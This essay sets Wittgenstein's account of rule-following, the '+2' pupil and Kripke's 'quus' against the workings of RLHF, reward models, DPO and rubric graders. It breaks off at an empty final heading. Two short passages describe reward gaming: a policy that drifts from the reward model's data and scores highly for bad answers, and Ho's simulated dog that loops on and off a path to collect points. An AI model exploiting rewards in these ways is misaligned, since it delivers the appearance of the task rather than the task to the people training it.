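# Human feedback training and Wittgenstein's account of correction by a community

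## What did Wittgenstein think training and correction do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's approval of its answers. Approval can affect a learner in different ways. A teacher who ticks a sum lets the pupil know that the sum is right. A keeper who throws a seal a fish after a trick makes the seal more likely to repeat the trick, but nobody supposes that the seal now knows which tricks are correct. Whether RLHF is more like the tick or the fish depends partly on how the method works and partly on what correction is. Discussions of what correction is usually start with Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge.

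Wittgenstein set out most of his thinking about training and correction in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which came out two years after his death. The book consists of numbered remarks, many of which read as an argument between two unnamed voices, and Wittgenstein rarely marks which voice is his. Sections 143 to 242 deal with rules. Readers have disagreed about these sections for decades, and much of the disagreement is about whether a learner needs a community in order to be right or wrong at all.

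### The pupil who goes wrong after 1000

The rule on the long escalators of the London Underground is to stand on the right and walk on the left. Many tourists cannot read the signs, but most of them stand on the right anyway. Martin Kusch uses this case in *Normativity and Community* (2002), a defence of the view that rules are social, to distinguish rule-conforming from rule-following behaviour. The tourists are rule-conforming because their behaviour fits the rule, whatever the reason for it. The Londoners are rule-following because the rule guides what they do and they can be mistaken by its standard. A Londoner who stands on the left has therefore made a mistake by her own standards, but a tourist who does the same has not made one by his.

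Wittgenstein's example is a pupil learning to write out series of numbers. In section 143 the teacher writes the natural numbers and the pupil copies them, at first perhaps with the teacher guiding his hand. After that, the teaching depends on the pupil continuing by himself. If he writes figures at random, the teaching breaks down. If he swaps each pair and writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we are tempted to say that he has misunderstood. Wittgenstein adds that no sharp line divides a random mistake from a systematic one. Even when the pupil gets the series right, no particular number of correct steps marks the point at which he has mastered it (section 145).

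In sections 151 to 155, Wittgenstein considers whether mastery is something behind the steps, such as a formula in the pupil's mind. A man watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly exclaims that he can go on. Perhaps the formula *n*² + *n* − 1 has occurred to him, perhaps he has noticed that the differences run 4, 6, 8, 10, or perhaps he just carries on writing. The formula could occur to him without his understanding it, so understanding cannot be the same as having the formula come to mind. The circumstances in which he says "I can go on" entitle him to say it, for instance that he has learnt algebra and used such formulas before.

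In the famous case in section 185, the same pupil learns to write series on orders of the form "+*n*" and does well on tests up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue "+2" past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at what he is doing, but the pupil does not see the problem. He thought that this was how he had to do it, and he says that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples does not help. He naturally takes "+2" the way other people would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Wittgenstein compares him to someone who, when another person points, looks from the fingertip back towards the wrist.

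Every answer the pupil gave up to 1000 fit both the teacher's rule and his own, so no amount of marking within that range could have distinguished the two rules.

In sections 186 to 190, Wittgenstein argues that the teacher cannot settle the disagreement by saying that he meant 1002 to come after 1000. The teacher never thought about whether 1868 should follow 1866, or 100036 follow 100034. He may say that he meant the pupil always to write the next number but one, and that all the steps follow from that, but he and the pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence at 1000. Wittgenstein accepts that the teacher "already knew" the answer in the ordinary sense that he would have said 1002 if asked, just as he might say that he would have jumped in if someone had fallen into the water. The mistake is to picture his mind as having taken all the steps in advance. In another ordinary sense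 the order does determine the steps, because people who have had the same training all take the same step at the same point. The criterion of how someone means a formula is the way people regularly use it and teach it.

### The paradox and the signpost

The difficulty with the pupil arises with any rule. In section 198 one of the voices asks how a rule can teach me what to do at this point, when whatever I do fits the rule on some interpretation. By an interpretation Wittgenstein means one expression of a rule substituted for another, as when someone explains "+2" as "write the next number but one". Adding more interpretations doesn't help, since the pupil can take each new expression in his own way too. In section 201 Wittgenstein draws out the paradox that if every course of action can be made to accord with a rule, then no rule determines any course of action. But then every course of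 action can also be made to conflict with the rule, so there is neither accord nor conflict, and talk of following rules is empty.

Wittgenstein says it is a misunderstanding to think that rules can't determine how we act because any action can be interpreted as following a rule. He argues that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what we call "following the rule" and "going against it" in actual cases. For example, I respond to a signpost as I do because I was trained to respond that way. An imagined objector says this explains only how people came to go by signposts, not what going by one consists in. Wittgenstein replies that training is only part of his account, because a person can go by a signpost only where there is a custom of using them.

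In sections 199 and 202, Wittgenstein builds on this by describing following a rule, making a report, giving an order and playing chess as customs. He writes that there could not have been only one occasion on which only one person followed a rule. Following a rule is a *practice*, which here means a shared, established way of acting in which performances count as right or wrong. Thinking that one is following a rule is different from following it. Nobody can therefore follow a rule "privately", because then thinking one was following it would be the same as following it.

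Following a rule also requires regularity. Section 237 describes a man who runs one leg of a pair of compasses along a line and draws a second line with the other leg, opening and closing the compasses as he goes. He watches the first line intently, as if it governed every adjustment, but nobody else can see any regularity in the adjustments or learn the procedure from him. Wittgenstein concludes that the line may seem to prompt the man but is not a rule, so looking guided, and perhaps feeling guided, is not enough to be following one.

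### Drill, and teaching that supplies a rule

In sections 5 and 6 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes how people enter a custom through training. A small child learning to talk does not receive explanations, because a child who cannot yet ask what something is called cannot follow an explanation of its name. The child instead undergoes *Abrichtung*, the German word for training animals such as dogs and horses. Wittgenstein imagines a tribe of builders whose whole language consists of a few calls such as "block" and "slab". Adults point to a slab, say the word, and train the children to fetch the right stone when someone calls for it. The pointing does not fix what the children learn, since Wittgenstein says that the same pointing with different training would have produced a quite different understanding. He compares this to connecting a rod and a lever to set up a brake,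 which works only given the rest of the mechanism, because a lever separated from it may be anything, or nothing.

Section 208 describes how to teach someone who does not yet have words like "same" and "regular". The teacher gives examples and exercises, has the pupil copy him, and influences him by expressions of agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. This is much like a training loop that runs on approval. Wittgenstein insists, though, that the teacher communicates no less than he knows himself, so there is no deeper understanding held back for the pupil to guess at. He also distinguishes teaching that applies only to the examples given from teaching that "points beyond" them, though the gestures of approval might be the same in both.

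The teacher's head-shake is a correction, in the sense used here, only if the teacher is treating the pupil's performance as wrong by a standard. Making the performance less likely is not enough. Wilfrid Sellars, Robert Brandom and Hannah Ginsborg later tried to explain exactly what the difference is. Wittgenstein's own most explicit attempt predates the *Investigations* and is in the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his Cambridge class in 1933–34.

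In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein considers a person who learns the word "yellow" from someone who points at yellow things and says the word, and who later picks a yellow ball out of a bag when told to. The teaching can be understood in two ways. It may be a *drill*, which causes a behaviour without giving the learner a rule to use. Wittgenstein compares this to wiring a switch to a bulb, where a broken wire corresponds to forgetting the word. On this view, it is a hypothesis that the teaching caused the behaviour, since the same behaviour could in principle have come about without it. Or the teaching may have supplied a rule that the learner actually uses, such as a chart of colour names that he consults before choosing.

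Wittgenstein distinguishes acting in accord with a rule from acting in a way that involves it. For example, someone writes 1 2 3 4 and asks me to square the numbers, and I write 1 4 9 16 underneath. My answers accord with the rule of squaring, but they accord equally with any number of other rules. If I had written out the algebraic rule and worked from it, only that rule would have been *involved* in what I did. Wittgenstein counts a rule as involved when its expression forms part of the calculation, whether on paper or in the head.

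In the same pages, Wittgenstein separates reasons from causes. Suppose I tell someone to paint a patch red and then ask why he chose that colour. He gives a reason if he points to the sample I once labelled "red" and shows that his patch matches it. This is still a reason if he painted automatically and thought of the sample only afterwards, though Wittgenstein then calls it a justification *post hoc*. The painter gives a cause instead if he says that someone once showed him the colour while saying "red", and that the colour has come to mind ever since when he hears the word. We can establish a cause only by observation, but a person can give his reason without running experiments.

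This distinction does not exactmatch the one between conforming to a rule and following it. A fluent chess player who never consults the rules fails the *Blue Book*'s test, because the rules are not involved in her playing, yet she is plainly following them and can be caught breaking them. Section 201 of the *Investigations* suggests a second weakness in the test, because a learner can interpret a written formula in his own way, as he can any other expression. The "+2" pupil could write "add 2" at the top of the page and still put 1004 after 1000. The idea that survives from the earlier discussion is that a rule-follower can *use* the rule as a reason, before or after acting.

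If someone asks me how I know how to continue a pattern, my reasons soon give out, and then I act without them (section 211). In section 217 Wittgenstein says that once he has exhausted his justifications he has reached bedrock, his spade turns, and he is inclined to say that this is simply what he does. In section 219 he says that he follows the rule blindly. These remarks count against the argument that a learner whose behaviour comes from drill cannot be following rules. Kusch comes close to that argument when he says that conditioned behaviour can never be rule-following because a person can break a rule on purpose. For Wittgenstein, everyone starts with drill, and everyone acts without reasons once their justifications run out. In the signpost remark he does not deny that training is a cause, but adds that there is also a custom.

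### Agreement

A custom needs people who mostly react alike. In section 206, Wittgenstein asks which of two people is right if they respond differently to the same order and the same training, and he does not answer. In section 207, he imagines a people who seem to talk as they work, but whose sounds have no regular connection with what they do. They get confused if someone gags them, so the sounds serve some purpose, but there is not enough regularity for us to call them a language.

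Sections 240 to 242 describe the normal case, in which mathematicians do not come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule. This lack of dispute is part of the scaffolding on which language rests. Wittgenstein denies that human agreement therefore decides what is true. People say things that are true or false, and they agree in the *language* they use, which is agreement in "form of life" and not in opinions. By a form of life he means, roughly, the activities into which speaking is woven, and he says elsewhere in the book that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life. Communication also requires agreement in judgements, not only in definitions. In his example, describing how to measure is different from obtaining results, but if the results were never constant, there would be nothing to call measuring.

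### Kripke's sceptic

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke turned these ideas into an argument short enough to teach from one page. Many Wittgenstein scholars spent much of the rest of the century arguing about the book. Perissinotto and Valeri (2024) remark in *The Philosophical Investigations and Its Seventieth Anniversary* that Kripke's interpretation sometimes seemed more important than Wittgenstein's text.

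Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic says that, given what you have always meant by "plus", you should have answered 5. On his account you have always meant *quus*, a function that works as follows:

- if *x* and *y* are both smaller than 57, *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*;
- otherwise, *x* quus *y* = 5.

All your past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic accepts arithmetic and grants you a perfect memory, but he asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

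You might answer that you were always disposed to say 125. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), who apply the argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, ask how you know that this is a plus disposition and not a quus disposition. An opponent could reply that you have one or the other whether or not you know which. Kripke has stronger objections. A person's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long to take in within a lifetime, but addition covers all numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, and what he means is whatever he tends to do, then he is correctly computing a different function. His dispositions determine what he will say, but not what he *should* say.

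Kripke accepts the sceptic's main point, that no fact about an individual taken alone makes it true that they mean addition. He asks instead when we are entitled to *say* that someone means addition. A teacher says so of a child who has given enough answers that agree with the teacher's own, and takes it back if the child starts giving bizarre ones. The community's agreement justifies the description. In a passage that Kusch quotes, Kripke says that the community can say this of anyone who passes the tests it applies to its members.

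Barman and colleagues go further than Kripke, claiming that an answer is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. Kripke expressly declined to define the sum of two numbers as whatever most people would give. The stronger claim implies that a whole community could never be wrong.

### Does following a rule take a community?

The community view holds that rule-following requires a community whose agreement sets the standard. The main argument for it starts from section 202. To follow a rule, a person must be able to think he is following it and be wrong. A person wholly on his own can check or revise his verdicts only by making further verdicts of his own. Other people give him something his verdicts can fail to match.

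Defenders of the community view disagree about how much community is needed. Norman Malcolm, who had been Wittgenstein's student, held that the person must at some time have taken part in a group that follows rules. This includes Robinson Crusoe, who was shipwrecked as an adult, but excludes someone isolated from birth. Kripke is more lenient. He says that if we call even an isolated person a rule-follower, we are "taking him into our community" and applying our tests to him. Kusch is much stricter. He thinks a person can follow a rule only while belonging to a group whose other members follow the same rule.

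On the other side, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker imagine a Crusoe who decorates his walls with a pattern of dashes and dots. He notices four dots where there should be three, shows annoyance, rubs one out, and checks the marks nearby against a master pattern. They think his corrective behaviour shows both that he is following a rule and which rule it is. Meredith Williams, whom Kusch quotes with approval, replies that nothing in such a bare world distinguishes correcting a slip from changing the rule or rebelling against it, so what looked like annoyance might have been defiance.

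I do not think this reply succeeds as it stands. One gesture is ambiguous, but after months of checking against the same master pattern, it would be a strain to interpret Crusoe's behavior as defiance, and one can tell equally strained stories about a whole village. Williams's deeper point, that the master pattern does not determine how Crusoe should apply it, is correct. But this is the paradox of section 201 again, and it is as much a problem for groups as for Crusoe.

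Simon Blackburn argues that one person's successive moments are related to one another as the members of a community are, so if the members may congratulate themselves on agreeing, so may Crusoe on Monday and Crusoe on Tuesday. Michael Esfeld replies that Monday's Crusoe cannot answer back, which is a good reply and one that Kusch also adopts. Other people can object while I am still talking, and they can refuse to give in. A past self can do neither, so today's Crusoe always settles any disagreement.

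Colin McGinn objects that if a catastrophe killed everyone else while you slept, you would still be able to add when you woke up. Kusch replies that this merely restates McGinn's position. The objection has little force against Malcolm, since the survivor grew up among people. It seems to me to have more force against Kusch's own strict version, because he has to say that the survivor lost the rules of addition overnight. McGinn also argues that every rule must have had a first follower, its inventor, who by definition followed it alone. Kusch's counterexample is rugby, whose inventor could not have followed its rules alone. Rugby shows that rules can begin with several people at once, but not that every rule must, and a card game for one player looks like an exception.

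Kusch quotes a sharper form of the parity worry from John McDowell. If a lone person cannot tell what seems right to him from what is right, how can a community? Whatever it approves will seem to it to fit the rule. Donna Summerfield replies that an individual in a community can still be wrong about what seems right to him, because he can be out of step with the others. This answers the worry about individuals but not the one about communities. For example, a table of logarithms can contain a wrong digit that every user copies for decades, and their agreement hides the mistake until someone recalculates the entry.

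McDowell's larger complaint is that Kripke and many of his critics assume something must bridge the gap between a rule and an action, and argue over whether it is a state of the individual or the verdict of a group. But there seems to be a gap only if understanding a rule always means interpreting it, and Wittgenstein calls that idea the misunderstanding. For McDowell, someone brought up in the custom of signposts sees which way the signpost points, and nothing further has to justify this. The community matters because people acquire the ability there, not because its majority decides what is correct. I think McDowell's reading fits section 201 better than Kripke's does, since Kripke treats as a real discovery what Wittgenstein calls a confusion. But McDowell's reading offers much less of a test, because it does not help an outsider decide, in a doubtful case, whether a learner has acquired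 the ability or only its outward signs.

The text does not settle whether Crusoe's case is possible. "Only one person, only once" in section 199 may rule out a single performer or only a single performance, and "privately" in section 202 may mean "alone" or "in a way that nobody else could learn". In a passage Kusch also quotes, Leslie Stevenson doubts that our concepts offer guidance on people isolated from birth, because nobody has had to decide what to say about such a person. That seems sensible. Few people dispute the more modest claim that rule-following as we know it develops within customs.

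### Four conditions for correction

Wittgenstein never lists the conditions a response to a learner must meet to count as correction by a rule. One can assemble four from the passages above, but the grouping is not his, and he might well have disliked it.

1. Assessment. Someone treats the performance as right or wrong by a standard, as opposed to merely encouraging or discouraging it. This comes from section 201, where grasping a rule shows itself in what people call following it and going against it.
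2. Shared practice. The assessment belongs to an established way of acting that others take part in, as going by a signpost does in sections 198 and 199. A single person's momentary liking would not do.
3. Going on to new cases. There is a right answer in cases for which the trainer has not yet given one. The "+2" pupil in section 185 is wrong at 1000 although nobody had ever shown him that step, and section 208 speaks of teaching that points beyond its examples.
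4. Uptake by the learner. The learner uses the standard to correct itself and to justify what it does, like the man in the *Blue Book* who holds his red patch against the sample.

Uptake is the loosest of the four conditions. Everyone runs out of justifications at some point (section 217), and in section 236 Wittgenstein mentions calculating prodigies who reach the correct result but cannot say how. He asks whether we should say that they do not calculate, and answers only that there is a family of cases. A learner that corrects its own mistakes but explains them badly would still meet much of the condition, while a small child still in training meets hardly any of it.

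Baker and Hacker, Blackburn, and McGinn reject the condition of shared practice. They can accept the other three conditions if the learner may be his own assessor. On their view, a Crusoe who paints a pattern on his walls can judge his own work, has a right way to continue the pattern on a bare stretch of wall, and corrects his mistakes. Malcolm and Kusch would say that without a shared practice he doesn't meet the other three conditions either. McDowell keeps the condition of shared practice but denies that agreement among the practice's members is what makes an answer right.

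## How do raters' judgements change a model?

In Wittgenstein's classroom, the pupil sees the teacher shake his head. In RLHF, a rater's judgement goes through two rounds of calculation before it changes any answer, and most of what the rater could have told the learner is lost. One can do these calculations by hand for a small example.

### From a pretrained model to a choice

Training starts from a pretrained model, a large neural network that engineers have adjusted on huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next word or piece of a word. Such a model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), a researcher who has trained many openly available models, gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", the model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", which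 would make sense in a list of quiz questions.

Engineers usually begin with demonstrations. People write good answers to sample prompts, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like them. The model is now a usable *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the learner's actions. It assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each prompt, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A program samples two of them, and a *rater*, a person who judges outputs for training, picks the better one.

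In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons like these to train models to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Researchers tried the method on language models two years later. In the main experiments, raters read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two each, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. About an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. People can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform one or write a formula for it. Christiano and colleagues also found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them.

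In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that about 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking yielded between 6 pairwise comparisons (for four answers) and 36 (for nine).

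### From choices to scores

Raters cannot judge every answer the policy might give, so engineers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. It usually starts as a copy of a language model with a new last layer, which puts out a single number for a prompt and an answer. Nobody supplies the correct values of these numbers. Training fits them to the raters' choices using the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and relates scores to choices as follows:

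P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If r(A) is 1.2 and r(B) is 0.2, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

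Suppose the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the rater will prefer answer A to answer B. If she picks A, training widens the gap between their scores a little. If she picks B, training narrows the gap, and the adjustment is about 2.7 times as large because the prediction was further off. After many thousands of such adjustments, the reward model can also score answers that no rater has seen.

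Only the gap between the scores enters the formula. Adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction, so no particular score means that an answer is right. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero, but this was only a convention. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer is often not correct, because the rater chose only the better of the answers on offer. A teacher who compared answers instead of ticking the right ones could tell the "+2" pupil that 1004 was a better answer than 1010 without ever mentioning 1002.

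### From scores to new probabilities

In the last stage, engineers adjust the policy so that it gives higher-scoring answers more often. They don't simply maximise the reward, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, and a policy that moves far from them can collect high scores for bad answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

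The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the starting ones. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this movement. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small one lets it move further to increase reward.

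The exact solution to this objective is each answer's starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), with the results rescaled to add up to 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Third | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products add up to 2.79, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The answer that the model used to give least often is now the most common, but the other two remain possible. These probabilities are the best compromise between reward and penalty. Their average reward is 1.35 and their penalty is 0.32, which leaves 1.03. Keeping the old policy would leave 0.70, since its average reward is 0.70 and its penalty is zero. Always giving the third answer would leave only 0.39, since the reward is 2 but the penalty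 is 1.61. With β at 0.5 instead, the probabilities would be about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

The multiplication also shows how much depends on the starting model. If the model would give another answer once in a million times, a reward of 2 raises that to less than three in a million. Lambert describes post-training, which is everything engineers do to a model after pretraining, as drawing out abilities the pretrained model already has. He thinks this description suits light post-training better than the heavy training of the strongest recent models.

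A real prompt has too many possible answers to list, so engineers approximate the solution by reinforcement learning. They repeatedly sample answers from the policy, score them with the reward model, and update the policy to make the higher-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so every reward was a prediction of raters' preferences about answers they had not judged.

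### What the calculation leaves out

InstructGPT's raters worked from detailed written instructions. The instructions for the final evaluations covered, for instance, when a much more helpful answer should rank above a slightly more truthful one. Raters also recorded whether an answer made up facts, gave harmful advice or broke a constraint in the prompt. But the formula for training the reward model uses only the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer. If raters preferred an answer because it got a date right, and it was also longer, that comparison fits a preference for length just as well as a preference for accuracy. The teacher of Wittgenstein's "+2" pupil had the same difficulty, since the examples below 1000 fit more than one rule. Other comparisons may separate the two explanations, but the rater could have stated the reason in one sentence.

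The formula also leaves out who the rater is. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 141 papers, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue that current RLHF often fails to model the context of a judgement, such as the rater's background and the situation they are judging in. They suggest that a full description would include how much the rater knew and how tired they were. Anything that shaped a rater's judgement but is missing from the training data is called *hidden context*.

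Training also discards most of the information about how confident raters were. In early work by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Lambert notes that training reduced each mark to a plain choice. Christiano and colleagues let raters call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each. Raters could also say that they could not compare the clips, but those pairs were left out of the data, so a rater's judgement that a question had no answer had no effect on training. The gap between two answers' scores reflects how often raters choose one over the other, but a prediction that raters will choose A 73% of the time fits a single rater who wavers as well as it fits a group of 100 in which 73 people are sure of A and 27 are sure of B.

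The policy cannot reply to the rater either. Ouyang and colleagues answered their raters' questions in a shared chat room, but the policy only receives a prompt, produces an answer and gets a number before the episode ends. Engineers can repeat the cycle and have raters judge the updated policy, which allows a slow sort of exchange, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Esfeld's complaint about Monday's Crusoe, that he cannot answer back, applies to both the rater and the policy.

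These losses were partly a trade-off for a method that worked. Christiano and colleagues trained systems on tasks for which nobody could write down a reward, using feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, think that the method also inherited assumptions that suit people badly. The word "reward" comes from the study of animal conditioning, and much of the mathematics comes from control engineering, where success can mean something as definite as using the least energy. Applying these tools to human judgement assumes that any preference can be measured as a quantity, and that the quantity doesn't change during optimisation.

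### Ratings, critiques and demonstrations

Some other kinds of feedback keep more of the rater's judgement. A rating scores a single answer, for example from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent". Unlike a comparison, it can record that both answers are bad. But engineers often turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one, which discards how good or bad each answer was. Other methods train directly on judgements of single answers, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down from a chatbot user.

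Unlike a rating or a comparison, a written critique can give the rater's reason. Lambert says that critiques are more complicated to collect. Someone also has to turn the critique into something that can change the policy's probabilities. One way is to have a model revise its answer using the critique and then train it to produce the revised answer. The policy then learns from an answer improved by the rater's reason, but the reason itself need not appear in the training data.

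A demonstration shows the policy what a good answer looks like, as Wittgenstein's teacher does when he writes out the natural numbers for the pupil to copy. Someone has to be able to produce that answer, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A demonstration also does not show which other answers would have been wrong. A comparison marks one answer as worse than another, though neither has to be good.

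Metz and colleagues call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback, and they want systems to combine several kinds. They imagine a household robot whose new owners show it where things go and comment on what it does. Most people would teach a human lodger the same way, rather than by showing him two videos of himself doing a chore and picking the better one.

### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

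Since the first ChatGPT, engineers have changed most parts of this procedure. One change, direct preference optimisation (DPO), removes the reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can work backwards from the probabilities in the objective's solution to the gaps between rewards. In the worked example, the third answer's probability grew by a factor of 2.65, while the first answer's shrank to 0.36 of its earlier value. The logarithms of these factors are 0.97 and −1.03, and they differ by 2, which is the gap between the two rewards. In DPO, engineers multiply this difference between logarithms by β and put it into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward gap. They can then train the policy directly on the raters' choices.

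*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO makes training much simpler to implement and more stable. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still does slightly better in several comparisons, but that developers of leading models use DPO widely because it is simple. DPO uses the same data, which still don't include the rater's reasons. Training with DPO also often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, though it lowers the rejected one's by more. Some of the lost probability may go to answers that nobody compared. Lambert says the practical effect is not well known.

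A second change is to replace the human raters with a model, which often judges answers against a written standard. This is called *AI feedback*, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first well-known case. People write a list of principles, and a model critiques and revises its own answers to fit them. The revised answers are used for fine-tuning. A model then compares pairs of answers using one or more of the principles, and its choices replace the raters' choices. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. For example, models used as judges tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own.

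Since late 2024, developers have increasingly used graders with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some items are hard rules, such as that the answer contains exactly five artefacts, and others are looser principles, such as that the language stimulates curiosity. Usually a model writes the rubric, and a model then grades answers against it to produce a reward. In another rubric, for science questions, each item has a weight, and common mistakes count against the answer. A rubric includes some of the reasons that a bare comparison leaves out, but the grader applies them, and the policy may still receive only the resulting number.

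The remaining source of reward is an automatic checker. If a problem has a known answer, a program can compare the policy's answer with it, and if the task is to write code, a program can run tests. Lambert and others named training with such rewards *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* in 2024. These rewards don't predict anyone's approval, but people still decide beforehand which problems are worth setting and what counts as solving them. Checkers also suit only some tasks. A program can easily check whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, but it is harder to write one that checks whether the poem is good.

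Developers now combine these methods. Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build in 2024, was trained on about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, and then with checkers on about 10,000 prompts. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek relied much more on checkers for its R1 model, and added preference-based reward models for general requests near the end. In several recipes from 2026, engineers train specialist models in different subjects, then train a single model to match all of them. Kimi K3 learned from nine such specialists.

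OpenAI and Anthropic have not published full details of how they train ChatGPT and Claude, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He says the leading companies still see human preference data as a competitive advantage. This suggests that raters still matter, although much of the reward may come from graders and checkers.

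## Is a reward a correction?

The first of the four conditions, assessment, requires someone to treat the model's answer as right or wrong by a standard. InstructGPT's raters seem to have done this, since they worked from detailed instructions. But the policy received only a number, so the question is how much of the raters' assessment that number conveyed.

### Behaviour shaped to a pattern

In a 1954 essay, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described a kind of behaviour between conforming to rules and following them. He was trying to avoid a regress. If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, the learner would first have to understand those rules, which would require another language with rules of its own. But it also seems wrong to say that fluent speakers merely happen to do what the rules require.

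Sellars gave the example of the dance a bee uses to direct the hive to food. No bee intends the pattern of the dance, yet each turn occurs because it belongs to the pattern, since natural selection favoured bees whose turns fitted together. Sellars called this *pattern-governed* behaviour. Children's speech becomes pattern-governed through selective reinforcement, as adults who have mastered the language encourage some responses and discourage others. A child learns to go from "It has been raining" to "The streets are wet" without having any rule in mind.

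The adults do have a rule, or could state one if asked. Sellars called it a rule of criticism, a rule about how things ought to be. Such a rule can apply to something that has no concept of it. A clock ought to strike on the hour, and if it doesn't, somebody ought to mend it. Similarly, a small child ought to call red things "red", and her parents ought to teach her to do so long before she has any obligation herself.

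RLHF is closer to this than to the seal and its fish. The keeper wants the trick but does not think it correct, whereas an InstructGPT rater picked the better answer by a written standard that the policy did not need to understand. Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, agree that a chatbot's behaviour is pattern-governed, because it is regular and produced by selective reinforcement. But they think that a community nudges a child into the pattern, whereas a machine-learning algorithm, which people create and run, institutes the chatbot's rule.

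That description fits pretraining better than RLHF. Nobody assesses anything while a model learns to predict web text, because the right next word is whatever the author wrote, even if it is misspelled. In RLHF, the raters' choices determine whether each probability goes up or down, and the algorithm determines how far. The raters got their idea of a good answer from instructions that people at OpenAI wrote, so in Sellars's terms the rule of criticism belongs to the people who wrote them.

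Janović and Babič see self-correction as another difference. A child who takes on a norm also learns to react when she or anyone else breaks it. A chatbot, they suggest, acquires only a kind of imperfect immunity to breaking the rule, and revises an output only when a user asks it to. This was a fair description of early chatbots, but newer models that write out long reasoning before answering often catch their own mistakes without being asked, and Constitutional AI starts with a model criticising its own answers. But self-correction matters more to uptake than to assessment, since a teacher could still judge a learner by a standard even if the learner never corrected herself.

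### What people mean when they reward a learner

Even if raters assess answers by a standard, the learner may not interpret their rewards as they intend. In 2019, the cognitive scientist Mark Ho published three sets of experiments with Fiery Cushman, Michael Littman and Joseph Austerweil on whether people who teach by reward and punishment are trying to reinforce behaviour or to communicate which behaviour they want.

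Reinforcing and communicating call for different rewards. Suppose you are teaching a simulated dog to follow a path to a door, and you take away one point when it steps off the path and give it two when it steps back on. Each round trip earns the dog a point. If the dog maximises its points, it should step on and off the path for ever and never reach the door. If it takes the two points to mean "yes, like that", it will stay on the path. A teacher therefore has to keep track of the totals when reinforcing but not when communicating. Ho and his co-authors found that people had a strong bias towards using rewards to communicate, even where a learner that maximised reward could exploit them.

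RLHF uses a rater's choice partly as communication and partly as reinforcement. Engineers fit the reward model to the choices as evidence of what raters prefer, which is roughly how people treat a message. But they then adjust the policy to increase the reward model's score, so the policy learns like the dog that collects points. InstructGPT's raters chose between answers, whereas Ho's participants handed out points. A chatbot user who clicks "thumbs up" is more like Ho's participants, and probably thinks she is telling the model something.

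### When the sanction is the mistake

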